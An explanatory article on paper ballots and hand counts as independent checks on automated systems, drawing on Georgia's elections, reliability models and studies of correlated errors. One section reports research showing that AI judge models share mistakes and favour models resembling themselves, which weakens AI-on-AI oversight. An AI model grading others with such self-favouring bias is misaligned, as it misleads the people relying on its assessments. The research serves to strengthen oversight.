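# Paper Ballots, Hand Counts and Other Analog Fallbacks as Independent Last-Resort Checks

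## How votes are recorded, counted and checked

An analog fallback is a record or procedure that people can use to reach a result without the automated system it backs up. The most developed example is paper ballots and people who can count them by hand. In the United States, scanners usually do the counting, and officials then check the count in several ways before they declare it final. Some of those checks use the same software as the count itself. The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that helps states run elections, notes in *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024) that officials who recheck ballots on different machines often reuse the same software and configuration files, which tell a scanner what each mark on the ballot means. If that software is wrong, the recheck can repeat the error, so officials need a way to check the result without it, such as counting the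 paper ballots by hand.

Courts, government agencies and newsrooms that rely on AI face the same question, because the tool that checks a document or decision may run on the same model as the tool that produced it, or on one trained on the same data. If both tools make the same mistake, people can find it only by checking a record that neither tool made.

### From the voter to the certified result

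Georgia is a convenient place to follow a ballot because all 159 counties use the same equipment. In 2020 it also held the largest hand tally of a single contest in US history, according to *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2020) by the Carter Center, a non-profit that observes elections around the world. The example here is a voter in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, in the general election of 3 November 2026.

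A poll worker confirms that a voter is eligible, and the voter makes her choices on a touchscreen. The touchscreen is a ballot-marking device, which prints a sheet showing her choices in plain text and in a QR code. She can read the text but not the code. She then feeds the sheet into a scanner, which reads the code, adds her votes to its totals and keeps the paper in an attached ballot box. The scanner and its software together are the tabulator. The Campaign Legal Center (2021), a legal advocacy group, explains that tabulators record their totals on memory devices.

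After the polls close, poll workers compare the number of voters who checked in with the number of ballots cast, then secure the ballots and memory devices and take them to the county elections office. Each handover is logged in the chain of custody, the record of who held the ballots, where and under what seals. Every later check depends on this record, because counting the ballots again proves little if someone has swapped or lost some in between. Election-night totals come from the memory devices and are unofficial.

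Over the following days the county canvasses the returns. Staff combine the totals from election day, early voting and mail, and decide which provisional ballots to count. Voters cast these when their eligibility is in doubt at the polling place. Staff also compare the number of voters with the number of ballots. The Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to the Canvass* advises doing this precinct by precinct, because that can reveal voters who received the wrong version of the ballot. According to Informing Democracy's *Canvass Certification*, Georgia has no separate canvass stage and does this work alongside tabulation.

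Fulton County's 2026 canvass followed scanner malfunctions at two early-voting sites, and the county identified 1,069 ballots for possible rescanning, according to CBS News' *Fulton County election officials begin post-election review* (2026). Reconciliation, which compares the number of physical ballots with the machine totals, suits this kind of fault because the two totals differ when a scanner fails to record ballots. It would miss a scanner that recorded every ballot but credited some to the wrong candidate, because the totals would still match.

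County officials then certify the results, attesting that the tabulation and canvass are complete and accurate. In the Election Assistance Commission's 2022 *Guide to Election Certification*, local deadlines ranged from one day after the election in New Hampshire to 30 days in West Virginia. Fulton's board scheduled its meeting for 9 November, the last day Georgia allowed.

On 12 November, randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice while Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state and chief election official, looked on. The digits from such a roll start the program that picks the ballots to audit, so nobody can know the selection in advance. This roll opened a record 20 risk-limiting audits, which Raffensperger ordered while saying that he already stood by the results, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). In a risk-limiting audit, people read a random sample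 of the paper ballots and enlarge it until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand. State law capped it at 6% for 2026, according to *Georgia Audit Laws* by Verified Voting, a non-profit that tracks voting technology.

Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit* (2026) set a deadline of 17 November for the county's part of the audit, to be held in a building open to the public. State certification was due on 20 November, and Tagami (2026) reported in *It's official* that Raffensperger had certified the results by 21 November. Any recount usually follows certification. A candidate or a voter may request it, a judge may order it, or a narrow margin may trigger it.

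By the Carter Center's count, thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia require a post-election audit by law. Some finish the audit before they certify the results, while others start it only afterwards.

### Three ways of recording a vote

These checks require a record of each vote that can be examined later. From 2002 to 2019, Georgia's polling-place voters left no paper record. The state used about 27,000 Diebold touchscreens, known as direct-recording electronic machines. A voter inserted a card and made her selections, which the machine saved to a memory card, as WABE's *Lawmakers weigh seismic changes to Georgia's voting equipment* describes. The results came from that memory, so voters could not verify what the machine had stored and officials could not audit the outcome. Running a machine's total again would have produced the same number, right or wrong, and a printout of the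 total would have come from the same memory. A printer can partly solve this problem by showing each voter a paper record before she casts her ballot, but Georgia's machines had no such printer.

The system drew lawsuits for years. In August 2019 a federal court ruled that Georgia must replace the machines before the 2020 election and prepare hand-marked ballots and scanners as a contingency plan, according to *Federal Court* (2019) by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief against the machines. Raffensperger had already announced a contract with Dominion Voting Systems, as GPB reported in *Georgia Awards New Voting Machine Contract To Dominion Voting Systems*. StateScoop reported that the state planned to buy more than 30,000 ballot-marking devices and 3,500 scanners. The new system was in place for the primary of 9 June 2020.

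After the change, the ballot-marking device only prints votes, and a separate scanner counts them. The paper remains after the count, so people can go back to it. But each sheet records the voter's choices as both text and a code, and the scanner counts the code, which voters cannot read. If a faulty device printed the right text beside the wrong code, the voter would approve the sheet, the scanner would count something else, and a second scan would repeat the error. Only a person reading the text would find the mismatch. Georgia legislators banned the codes from the official count starting in July 2026, but they found no replacement in time and postponed the ban in June, according to ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026). The state now aims to have a new system for the 2028 elections.

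With a hand-marked paper ballot, the voter fills in ovals with a pen and a scanner reads those marks, so no software is involved in marking the ballot. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that around the time of Georgia's switch, about 70% of US voters used such ballots, while 12% still voted on machines without a paper ballot.

Voters who mark ballots by hand sometimes circle names or half-fill the ovals. After the November 2026 election in Kansas, state elections director Bryan Caskey attributed every discrepancy the audits found to voters who had not marked their ballots accurately, according to KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits*. A software check of 4.2 million Georgia ballots from the same month found 204 discrepancies, only 14 of them on sheets from ballot-marking devices, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm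 election ballot audit* (2026). Printed sheets are therefore easier to interpret, but hand-marked ballots give faulty software fewer chances to corrupt the record.

Georgia already uses hand-marked ballots for absentee voting, and polling places are supposed to switch to them when the touchscreens fail, for instance in a power cut. Travis Doss, who runs elections in Richmond County, said in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia election officials have no idea how to run elections after July* (2026) that his poll workers had never used this backup, and that a November election would need more than 60 versions of the ballot in his county alone. Machines still count the hand-marked ballots, so a county using them no longer depends on the touchscreens but still depends on the tabulators.

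### Audit, recount, recanvass and full hand count

In November 2020 Raffensperger announced that Georgia counties would count every presidential ballot by hand, and he called this a recount, a recanvass and an audit. These are separate procedures, and state law did not then permit hand recounts, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Recount or Audit*. Each procedure can affect the official result differently.

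| Procedure | What happens | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Officials check a sample of ballots against the reported count, as a routine, whatever the margin | From nothing to the winner, depending on state law |
| Recount | Officials count a contest again, by scanner or by hand, after a close result, a request or a court order | The totals, and so the winner |
| Recanvass | Counties go over their vote figures again to make sure they sent the state the right ones | The totals, where a county added or reported them wrongly |
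| Full hand count | People read and count every ballot in a contest | Whatever the audit or recount that includes it can change |

State laws differ most on audits. A traditional audit covers a fixed share of precincts or machines and tests whether the tabulators worked. The Carter Center found that the laws governing these audits rarely specify what officials should do if the sample doesn't match the result. A risk-limiting audit tests whether the reported winner actually won. Its sample never produces new totals, but if the sample fails to support the outcome, the audit expands to a full hand count, which determines the winner. *Best Practices*, a set of guidelines for post-election audits, recommends that every audit finish before results become final and either verify the outcome or correct it through a full recount.

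Even a sound audit that ends after certification may find a wrong result but be unable to correct it without a further step. Under Washington State's *WAC 434-262-070*, for example, only a recount or a court order can change a county's certified canvass report.

What a recount can catch depends on who or what reads the ballots. Georgia's 2020 recount, held after certification at Donald Trump's request, put all the ballots through scanners again. Rescanning can catch a jammed machine or a missed batch, but it would repeat an error in the shared software or configuration. The 2026 law that postponed the QR-code ban also introduced hand recounts for eight statewide offices, but only when the contest is first or second on the ballot and the margin is within half a percentage point. Contests for the US Senate and House are exempt.

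These procedures usually change vote totals only slightly. In Kansas in 2026, audits shifted fewer than 100 votes across three statewide contests, the closest of which had a margin of 5,600. A recount of 60 precincts in the US Senate race added two votes to the winner's total. A recanvass can change totals more if a county has reported a badly wrong figure, but nobody looks at the ballots, so it does not catch a tabulator's misreadings.

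### What a last-resort check needs

A last-resort check needs a record that the suspect system did not make or could not alter unnoticed, examiners who do not depend on that system, and the power to overturn its result. The Election Assistance Commission lists the requirements for evidence-based elections as trustworthy ballots, secure custody, and audits that show the outcome is consistent with the ballots. The list does not include the power to overturn a result, although the Commission notes in the same guide that some audits can legally escalate until officials correct a wrong outcome.

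Georgia's old touchscreens did not keep an adequate record of votes that could be checked independently of the software. A paper ballot can provide one, and specialists call a voting system with such a record software-independent. Georgia also runs a ballot-image audit, in which software recounts the votes from the scanners' pictures of the ballots. Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026) covered 2,081,900 images from the May primary, taken by tabulators now branded Liberty Vote. A second company's software could well expose a counting error in the tabulators. But if a scanner stored a false picture, both counts would be wrong, and someone would have to check the paper ballots to find the error.

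People who read ballots do not share the scanner's faults, though they make mistakes of their own. They also need to know that they have all the ballots. Auditors draw their sample from a ballot manifest, which lists every container, its location and the number of ballots it holds. The Carter Center advises counties to reconcile the manifest's totals with the number of voters in the pollbooks. The pollbook count does not come from the tabulator, but it is not wholly separate from it, because Georgia bought its electronic pollbooks in the same Dominion contract as its scanners.

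A result can be overturned only for a limited time. In 2026 Fulton County's deadline for finishing its audit fell three days before state certification. In 2020 Georgia's counties counted the presidential ballots by hand from 13 to 18 November. If an audit had shown only at the 2026 deadline that a statewide contest needed a full hand count, counties would have had less time than the last such count took, unless someone moved the certification date.

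## Why checks fail together, and what an independent check adds

Georgia checked its November 2026 count in several ways. Counties compared the number of ballots with the number of voters, software recounted the votes from the scanners' ballot images, and people read a sample of the paper ballots. How well such checks protect a result depends on how often the same error gets past all of them, and the number of checks is a poor guide to that.

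### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, as when a county runs its ballots through a second scanner of the same model. Diversity means that the components do the job in different ways, as when a second company's software recounts the ballot images. Both terms describe how a system is built, while statistical independence describes how it fails. Two checks are independent if learning that one missed an error does not change the probability that the other missed it. The chance that both miss an error is then the product of their separate chances, so if each misses 5% of errors, both will miss the same error 0.25% of the time.

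Independent checks can therefore fail together only by coincidence. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail, as when a county loads the same faulty configuration file onto all its scanners. Engineers also speak of common cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these can defeat the purpose of redundancy.

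Diversity is meant to produce independence, but it does not always succeed. Spare hardware protects well against wear because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment. Software fails because of design mistakes, and according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, extra versions help only to the degree that those mistakes cause independent failures.

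Two checks can also fail together without having any part in common, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and every check catches them, while each check independently misses half of the remaining 10%. Each check then misses 5% of all errors, and both miss the same 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were fully independent. A decorrelated check tends not to fail from the same causes, or at the same time, as the check it backs up. Whatever its average accuracy, it has to do well on the cases the other check misses.

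### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike the whole group, and the rest happens to each component separately. When a shared cause occurs, the model assumes that every component in the group fails, a simplification that PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of software documentation, states explicitly. If one check misses an error with probability q, the probability that n checks of the same kind all miss it is approximately

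P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If each check misses 5% of errors and β is 0.1, all the checks miss the same 0.5% of errors (0.1 × 5%), and each separately misses another 4.5%. Two checks both miss 0.5% + (4.5%)², or about 0.70%, of errors. Adding more checks shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the 0.5% unchanged.

| Checks in place | Errors that all of them miss, β = 0.1 | The same if every check were independent |
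|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.70% | 0.25% |
| Three | 0.51% | 0.0125% |
| Four | 0.50% | 0.0006% |
| Three, plus an independent check that misses 30% | 0.15% | 0.004% |

A less accurate check can add more than a better one if it is independent of those already in place. With three checks in place, a fourth of the same kind removes less than 2% of the errors that still get through. The independent check removes 70% of them, even though it is six times as likely to miss an error, because it catches errors that the others miss because of a shared cause.

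The conclusion depends on several assumptions. First, β must be above zero, though it can be tiny: in this example, the weaker independent check beats a fourth similar one once β exceeds roughly 0.001. The order also matters. With only one check in place, adding a second of the same kind leaves 0.70% of errors undetected, while adding the independent one leaves 1.5%. The independent check becomes the better addition only after similar checks have caught most of the errors they can.

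The new check must also be independent of the old ones. If half of the shared causes also make it fail, about 0.33% of errors get past all four checks instead of 0.15%. A single check that disagrees with the others must be enough to start an investigation. If the majority result is accepted instead, the three similar checks override the independent one when it is right and they are wrong. The example ignores false alarms, and a check that often misses errors may also often report errors that do not exist. The 30% figure is arbitrary and is not an estimate of how accurately people count ballots, which a later section examines.

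### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority output is used. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), and wrote that no earlier experiment could settle it.

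Students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine versions came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

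Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Their individual failure rates imply about 127 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the mistakes that the researchers found occurred in more than one version, and versions from both universities failed together. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. One of the most experienced programmers made several of these common mistakes. The programmers worked separately but still found the same things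 difficult.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result concerned one small program. They concluded that systems built with N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that the method is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson rejected the attacks as inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

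Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI systems that write software. They combined five such systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Programs from different vendors, in different languages, often failed on the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

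Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average comes from one very bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. The worst groups failed 419 times, because at least two of their three programs contained the same mistake.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Two accurate language models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. In one public collection of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In another, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time,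 compared with 13% for random choice. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure they call CAPA. It takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest excess possible. Zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, so their figures may not carry over to free-form writing such as a court filing or a news report.

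AI "judges" are models that assess answers or other text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

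Kohli summarised this with a standard formula in which a panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar judges without limit would raise this only to about 2.6, a ceiling much like the 0.5% floor in the beta-factor example. People disagreed on some of the items, so a few of the judges' "errors" may reflect unclear questions. However, Kohli estimated that difficulty of this kind accounted for at most 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset.

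Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, each judged which of two answers was better. On 400 items they were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Items that all strong models find hard explained part of this, but not all of it. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation among six leading models from about 0.47 to 0.28.

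### Other developers' models as checks

A court or newsroom that uses one developer's model could have another developer's model check the work. This is fast and cheap, and it can catch some mistakes, as the voting programs did. But there is only weak evidence that switching developers makes errors much more independent. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only slightly more often than models from different companies did, by 2 percentage points in one collection and 7 in the other. Hossain and colleagues found no clear difference on the 400 items, with an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between models from the same one.

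A second model that errs on only about 8% of all items still misses 64% of the first model's errors. An independent check that misses 30% of errors would catch about twice as many.

Choosing a weaker model may help more than choosing a different developer. Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller models that anyone can download, which were wrong about a third of the time. Their errors correlated only 0.07 with those of the leading models, and adding them to a panel of six leading models raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Based on the reported averages, when a leading model is wrong, a small model would also be wrong roughly 43% of the time, compared with 54% for another leading model. The less accurate judge would therefore catch somewhat more of the leading model's errors, as in the beta-factor example.

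It would also raise a false alarm on about a third of the verdicts that the leading model got right, and someone would have to look into each alarm. When the models voted on the 400 items, adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different developers reached 93.3% when they voted without the others, so the panel worth the most independent votes was not the most accurate.

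Using a different type of automated judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate kind of judge. The study included only two decision models, so the finding may not hold for others. It also could not determine whether the shared errors came from the models or from instructions that every judge applied too literally.

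A second model that grades the first may also favor it if the two are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One judge marked a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a rival as 67% correct, although the rival was more accurate.

Models from different developers are therefore useful for catching ordinary slips before a person looks at the work. They are a poor last resort, because they make many of the same mistakes and usually examine the same document, so a forged exhibit could mislead them all. These comparisons between models do not show how far people's mistakes overlap with those of models. People share misconceptions too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

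### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid disabled several safeguards at once but left a manual one working. On 23 December, hackers cut off power to 225,000 customers of three electricity companies, according to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*. They opened circuit breakers through the companies' own control screens, as described in *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack*, an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK attack catalogue.

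They then attacked the means of recovery. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, reports that the attackers disabled the battery backups of two control centres, blocked remote control of many substations, erased data on company systems and jammed the customer call centres with phone calls. Staff had several ways to notice and repair a fault, and one group of attackers disrupted them together.

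Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand while the control system was still infected. All service returned within three to six hours, according to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. It warned that utilities that rely more on automation might not manage to restore large parts of their systems this way. The fallback needed breakers that people could operate by hand and staff who knew how. Georgia's emergency paper ballots raise the same concern about staff experience, since poll workers in Richmond County had never used them.

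The attack also shows a limit of the beta-factor model. Engineers estimate β from accidents, which only sometimes affect several components at once. Attackers look for whatever the safeguards have in common, so a β that fits accidents will understate the danger from attackers.

### Where checks can share a weakness

Finding those common points is routine in nuclear safety. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats components as candidates for common-mode failure when they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For checks on elections and on court or agency decisions, there are seven levels to examine.

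| Level | How two election checks can share a weakness | Does a hand count of paper avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The count and the ballot-image audit both use a scanner's false picture | Yes, if the paper shows what voters chose |
| Software | Two scanners load the same faulty configuration file | Yes |
| Supplier | One company provides the scanners and the electronic pollbooks | Mostly, though officials may compare the number of ballots with those pollbooks |
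| Staff | The same county employees run both checks | Often not |
| Funding | One county budget pays for both | No |
| Legal authority | One court or official can stop both | No |
| Beliefs | Everyone involved expects the machine total to be right | No |

The last four rows support a serious objection to analog fallbacks. The county that runs the scanners also hires and pays the hand counters, under the same state law and the same officials. If an independent check needs separate staff, money, authority and beliefs, a hand count organised by the county isn't independent, and the 0.15% in the beta-factor example is too optimistic.

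A hand count is not fully independent of the scanners it checks, because both depend on the same staff, funding, legal authority and beliefs. A second scanner or AI model depends on these too, and it usually also shares the first system's record or software. A hand count therefore removes causes of failure that the other checks leave in place. For example, a software error that moves votes from one candidate to another does not affect a person reading the names on a paper ballot.

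The four levels also differ in how they cause a failure. If money runs out or a judge stops the audit, the result goes unverified, but nobody mistakes it for a verified one. Legal authority can do lasting damage when officials seize the ballots, because every later check needs them. Otherwise the paper remains, and people can count it once the dispute is over.

Shared staff and shared beliefs are more dangerous because they can make a check fail without anyone noticing. A dishonest employee with access to both the scanners and the ballots could alter both. Honest counters who know the machine's total may read a doubtful ballot in the way that matches it, or assume that a mismatch is their own mistake and recount until the numbers agree. If their expectations always led them to the machine's total, the hand count would add nothing, however many people took part.

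Counties can reduce both risks without paying for a second election office. They can pair counters from rival parties, let the public watch, and withhold the machine total from the counters until they have written down their own.

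## Paper records that voters can verify

A hand count can correct a faulty tabulator only if the paper shows what the voters chose. There is little reason to doubt this when voters mark their ballots with a pen. When a touchscreen prints the ballot, software also produces the paper record, and only the voter can tell whether it is right.

### Software independence

The usual test for a voting system comes from *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), by Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at NIST, the US standards agency. They call a system software-independent if no undetected change or error in its software can cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. In other words, the software may go wrong without anyone noticing, as long as checking something outside it would reveal the wrong result.

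*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) starts from the observation that people can write far more complicated software than they can prove correct. It suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all of a system's software. If the adversary could change the winner without leaving evidence, the system is software-dependent. The adversary also represents ordinary programming mistakes, which can do the same damage.

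Officials may find out that a result is wrong and still not know who won. A voting system is strongly software-independent if they can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election. Whether they can do so can depend on the law. Rivest and Wack give the example of a touchscreen that also prints a paper trail. Officials can use the paper to correct an error if it can legally serve as the official record. Otherwise, the paper can only show that something went wrong, and people have to vote again.

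Software independence makes errors detectable but does not ensure that anyone checks for them. Rivest considers a rule that requires no audit when the winner's margin exceeds 10%. He argues that scanned paper ballots remain software-independent in a landslide because someone could still count them, although he thinks officials should always audit.

Federal voting guidelines have included the principle of software independence since 2021. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, tried to state it in formal logic and found that the original wording left a good deal open. Their basic version requires that, for every possible alteration of the software, either the altered software gives only results that the correct software could have given, or an audit rejects the election in at least one possible run. That is a weak guarantee, because the audit might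 accept the wrong result in every other run. A stricter version requires the audit to reject every run that ends in a wrong result.

The original wording also does not penalize false alarms, so a system that rejected every result would pass. It does not specify who has to detect an error, or whether that person needs evidence that would convince others. Jamroga and colleagues add that a system is software-independent only relative to the audits that officials can afford and the law provides for. By that reasoning, the same scanners and paper could pass in a state that allows hand counts and fail in one that forbids them.

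### Four voting systems compared

Software can go wrong when it records a vote or when it counts one. The table shows who could find each kind of error, assuming officials keep the paper safe.

| Voting system | Software records a vote wrongly | Software counts a vote wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-marked paper ballot | Cannot happen, because the voter marks the paper | People can find and correct it by reading the ballots |
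| Ballot-marking device, scanner reads the text | Only the voter can notice, before she casts the sheet | People can find and correct it by reading the text |
| Ballot-marking device, scanner reads a QR code | Only the voter can notice wrong text, but anyone who reads the text later can catch a wrong code | People can find and correct it by reading the text |
| Paperless machine | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |

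Hand-marked ballots pass even the strong form of the software-independence test, while paperless machines fail the basic form. Ballot-marking devices are harder to classify. Rivest counts them as software-independent because he assumes that enough voters check the printout, even though some never look at it. He wrote that voters might need more education if this assumption turned out to be false.

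The QR code seems to be the worst way of using paper, but a wrong code is easier to correct afterwards than wrong text. When only the code is wrong, a hand count of the text will correct the result, but if the voter misses an error in the text, every later count will repeat it.

Someone has to read the text in the contest concerned, and hand audits cover few contests. Georgia normally audits one contest but chose two for the May 2026 primary, according to Homan (2026), *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*. Enhanced Voting counted 1,785 contests in that primary.

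### What a voter can prove

Whether a device passes the test also depends on what counts as detecting an error. In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue that detection should mean producing evidence that other people can see. They call a system contestable if it can produce public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy whenever a software error has changed that outcome. This protects a candidate who was cheated. They call a system defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct, whatever went wrong with the software, which protects the officials from false accusations.

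Suppose a voter touches candidate A's name and the printed sheet shows candidate B. She knows something is wrong, but nobody else saw her screen because the ballot is secret. By the time the sheet comes out, the screen usually no longer shows her choices, and a hacked device could change the screen to match the paper. A poll worker will normally void the sheet and let her start again. That corrects her own vote, but she cannot prove the device was at fault, and other voters' wrong sheets stay in the ballot box.

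If someone falsely accuses ballot-marking devices of misrecording votes, officials cannot use the paper ballots to disprove the claim, because the devices printed them. Appel and colleagues therefore conclude that the devices are neither contestable nor defensible, and that voters who can mark a ballot with a pen should not use them.

Hand-marked ballots do not automatically meet their standard. Anyone with a pen and access to the ballots could alter them, so officials must also show that nobody did. But people know how to guard paper and can do it in front of witnesses, whereas nobody can witness what a voter touched on a screen.

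### How many voters check

If nearly all voters read their printouts, a cheating device would quickly draw complaints at the polling place. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested how many do. They turned old voting machines into ballot-marking devices that changed one contest at random on every printout, then ran a mock polling place at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants, who thought they were trying out a new type of voting machine, voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot.

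Of the 91 participants who received no extra help, about 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds. Only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. In an exit survey, 7.8% correctly identified the altered contest. Some participants who noticed a change thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

The researchers also tried to get people to check their ballots more carefully. A sign above the scanner made no difference, and 11 of the 30 people who voted while it was up did not notice it. A reminder at check-in did not help either. When poll workers spoke to voters after the ballot had printed, about 14% reported the error. The best result came from giving people a list of candidates to vote for and then asking whether they had reviewed each selection. In that group, 18 of 21 reported the error. But the names on the list were random, so these participants had an unusual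 reason to compare the paper with the list. Voters who bring their own list might do as well, but the experiment did not test that.

People can find errors when they look for them. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), participants had to check their printouts and made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. Instruction also helped in a study of a different machine, a dishonest kiosk that issued credentials for online voting. In *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), 10% of participants reported the kiosk's misbehaviour to staff, compared with 47% of those who had watched an instructional video.

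Observers at real elections have also found that many voters don't check their printed ballots. DeMillo, Kadel and Marks watched a Tennessee polling place in 2018, where half the voters did not inspect their ballots and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests, according to *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* on Princeton's CITP Blog. University of Georgia researchers observed more than 4,000 voters in 39 Georgia precincts, and fewer than half checked their ballots, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

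### What an official could conclude from complaints

Suppose faulty devices alter 1% of the votes in a contest, and 7% of voters check carefully enough to notice. Among 10,000 voters, 100 get a paper record with the wrong candidate, and 7 of them notice. If all 7 complain and vote again, 93 wrong votes remain. Each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 186 votes, or 1.86 percentage points. A polling place with 1,000 voters would receive, on average, less than one complaint.

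Voters also ask for a new ballot when they have touched the wrong name. Appel and colleagues suppose that 1% of voters do this when the devices work properly. In the example, an official would then expect 100 requests and receive 107. Chance would typically move the number by about ten either way, so she could conclude nothing from the seven extra requests.

In a large state there would be many extra requests. An official who accepted a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing the problem would need about 460,000 votes to tell a request rate of 1.07% from the normal 1%. She would also have to know the normal rate almost exactly, and it probably varies with the length and layout of the ballot.

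If she did become suspicious, she could take the devices out of service and have the remaining voters mark their ballots with pens. Experts who examined the devices might find tampering, but they could never prove that there had been none. A full hand count would not help, because the counters would read the 93 wrong votes just as the devices printed them. The only complete remedy is a new election, but seven complaints that nobody can prove would not justify one, because a few people could then overturn any result by lying.

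Bernhard and colleagues generalise this calculation. In a contest with margin m, where voters catch and correct a share d of the altered ballots, the share of voters who complain when an attack has just changed the winner is

a = m × d / (2 × (1 − d))

With a margin of half a percentage point and d at 7%, about one voter in 5,300 complains. For 1% of voters to complain, they would have to catch 80% of the altered ballots. If only 5% of voters used the devices, an attacker would have to alter a much larger share of their ballots, so catching 17% would be enough for 1% of device users to complain. Devices are therefore much safer when only the voters who need them use them.

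The same arithmetic provides some evidence in the devices' favour. If they had altered 1% of the votes in a contest with a million ballots, about 700 voters should have noticed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found no reports of misprinted ballots in Georgia's 2020 elections, which makes alteration on that scale unlikely. But voters who blame themselves will not report anything, and a poll worker may replace a sheet without recording why. The lack of reports is also weak evidence against an attack on a few dozen votes in a local contest.

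### The case for ballot-marking devices

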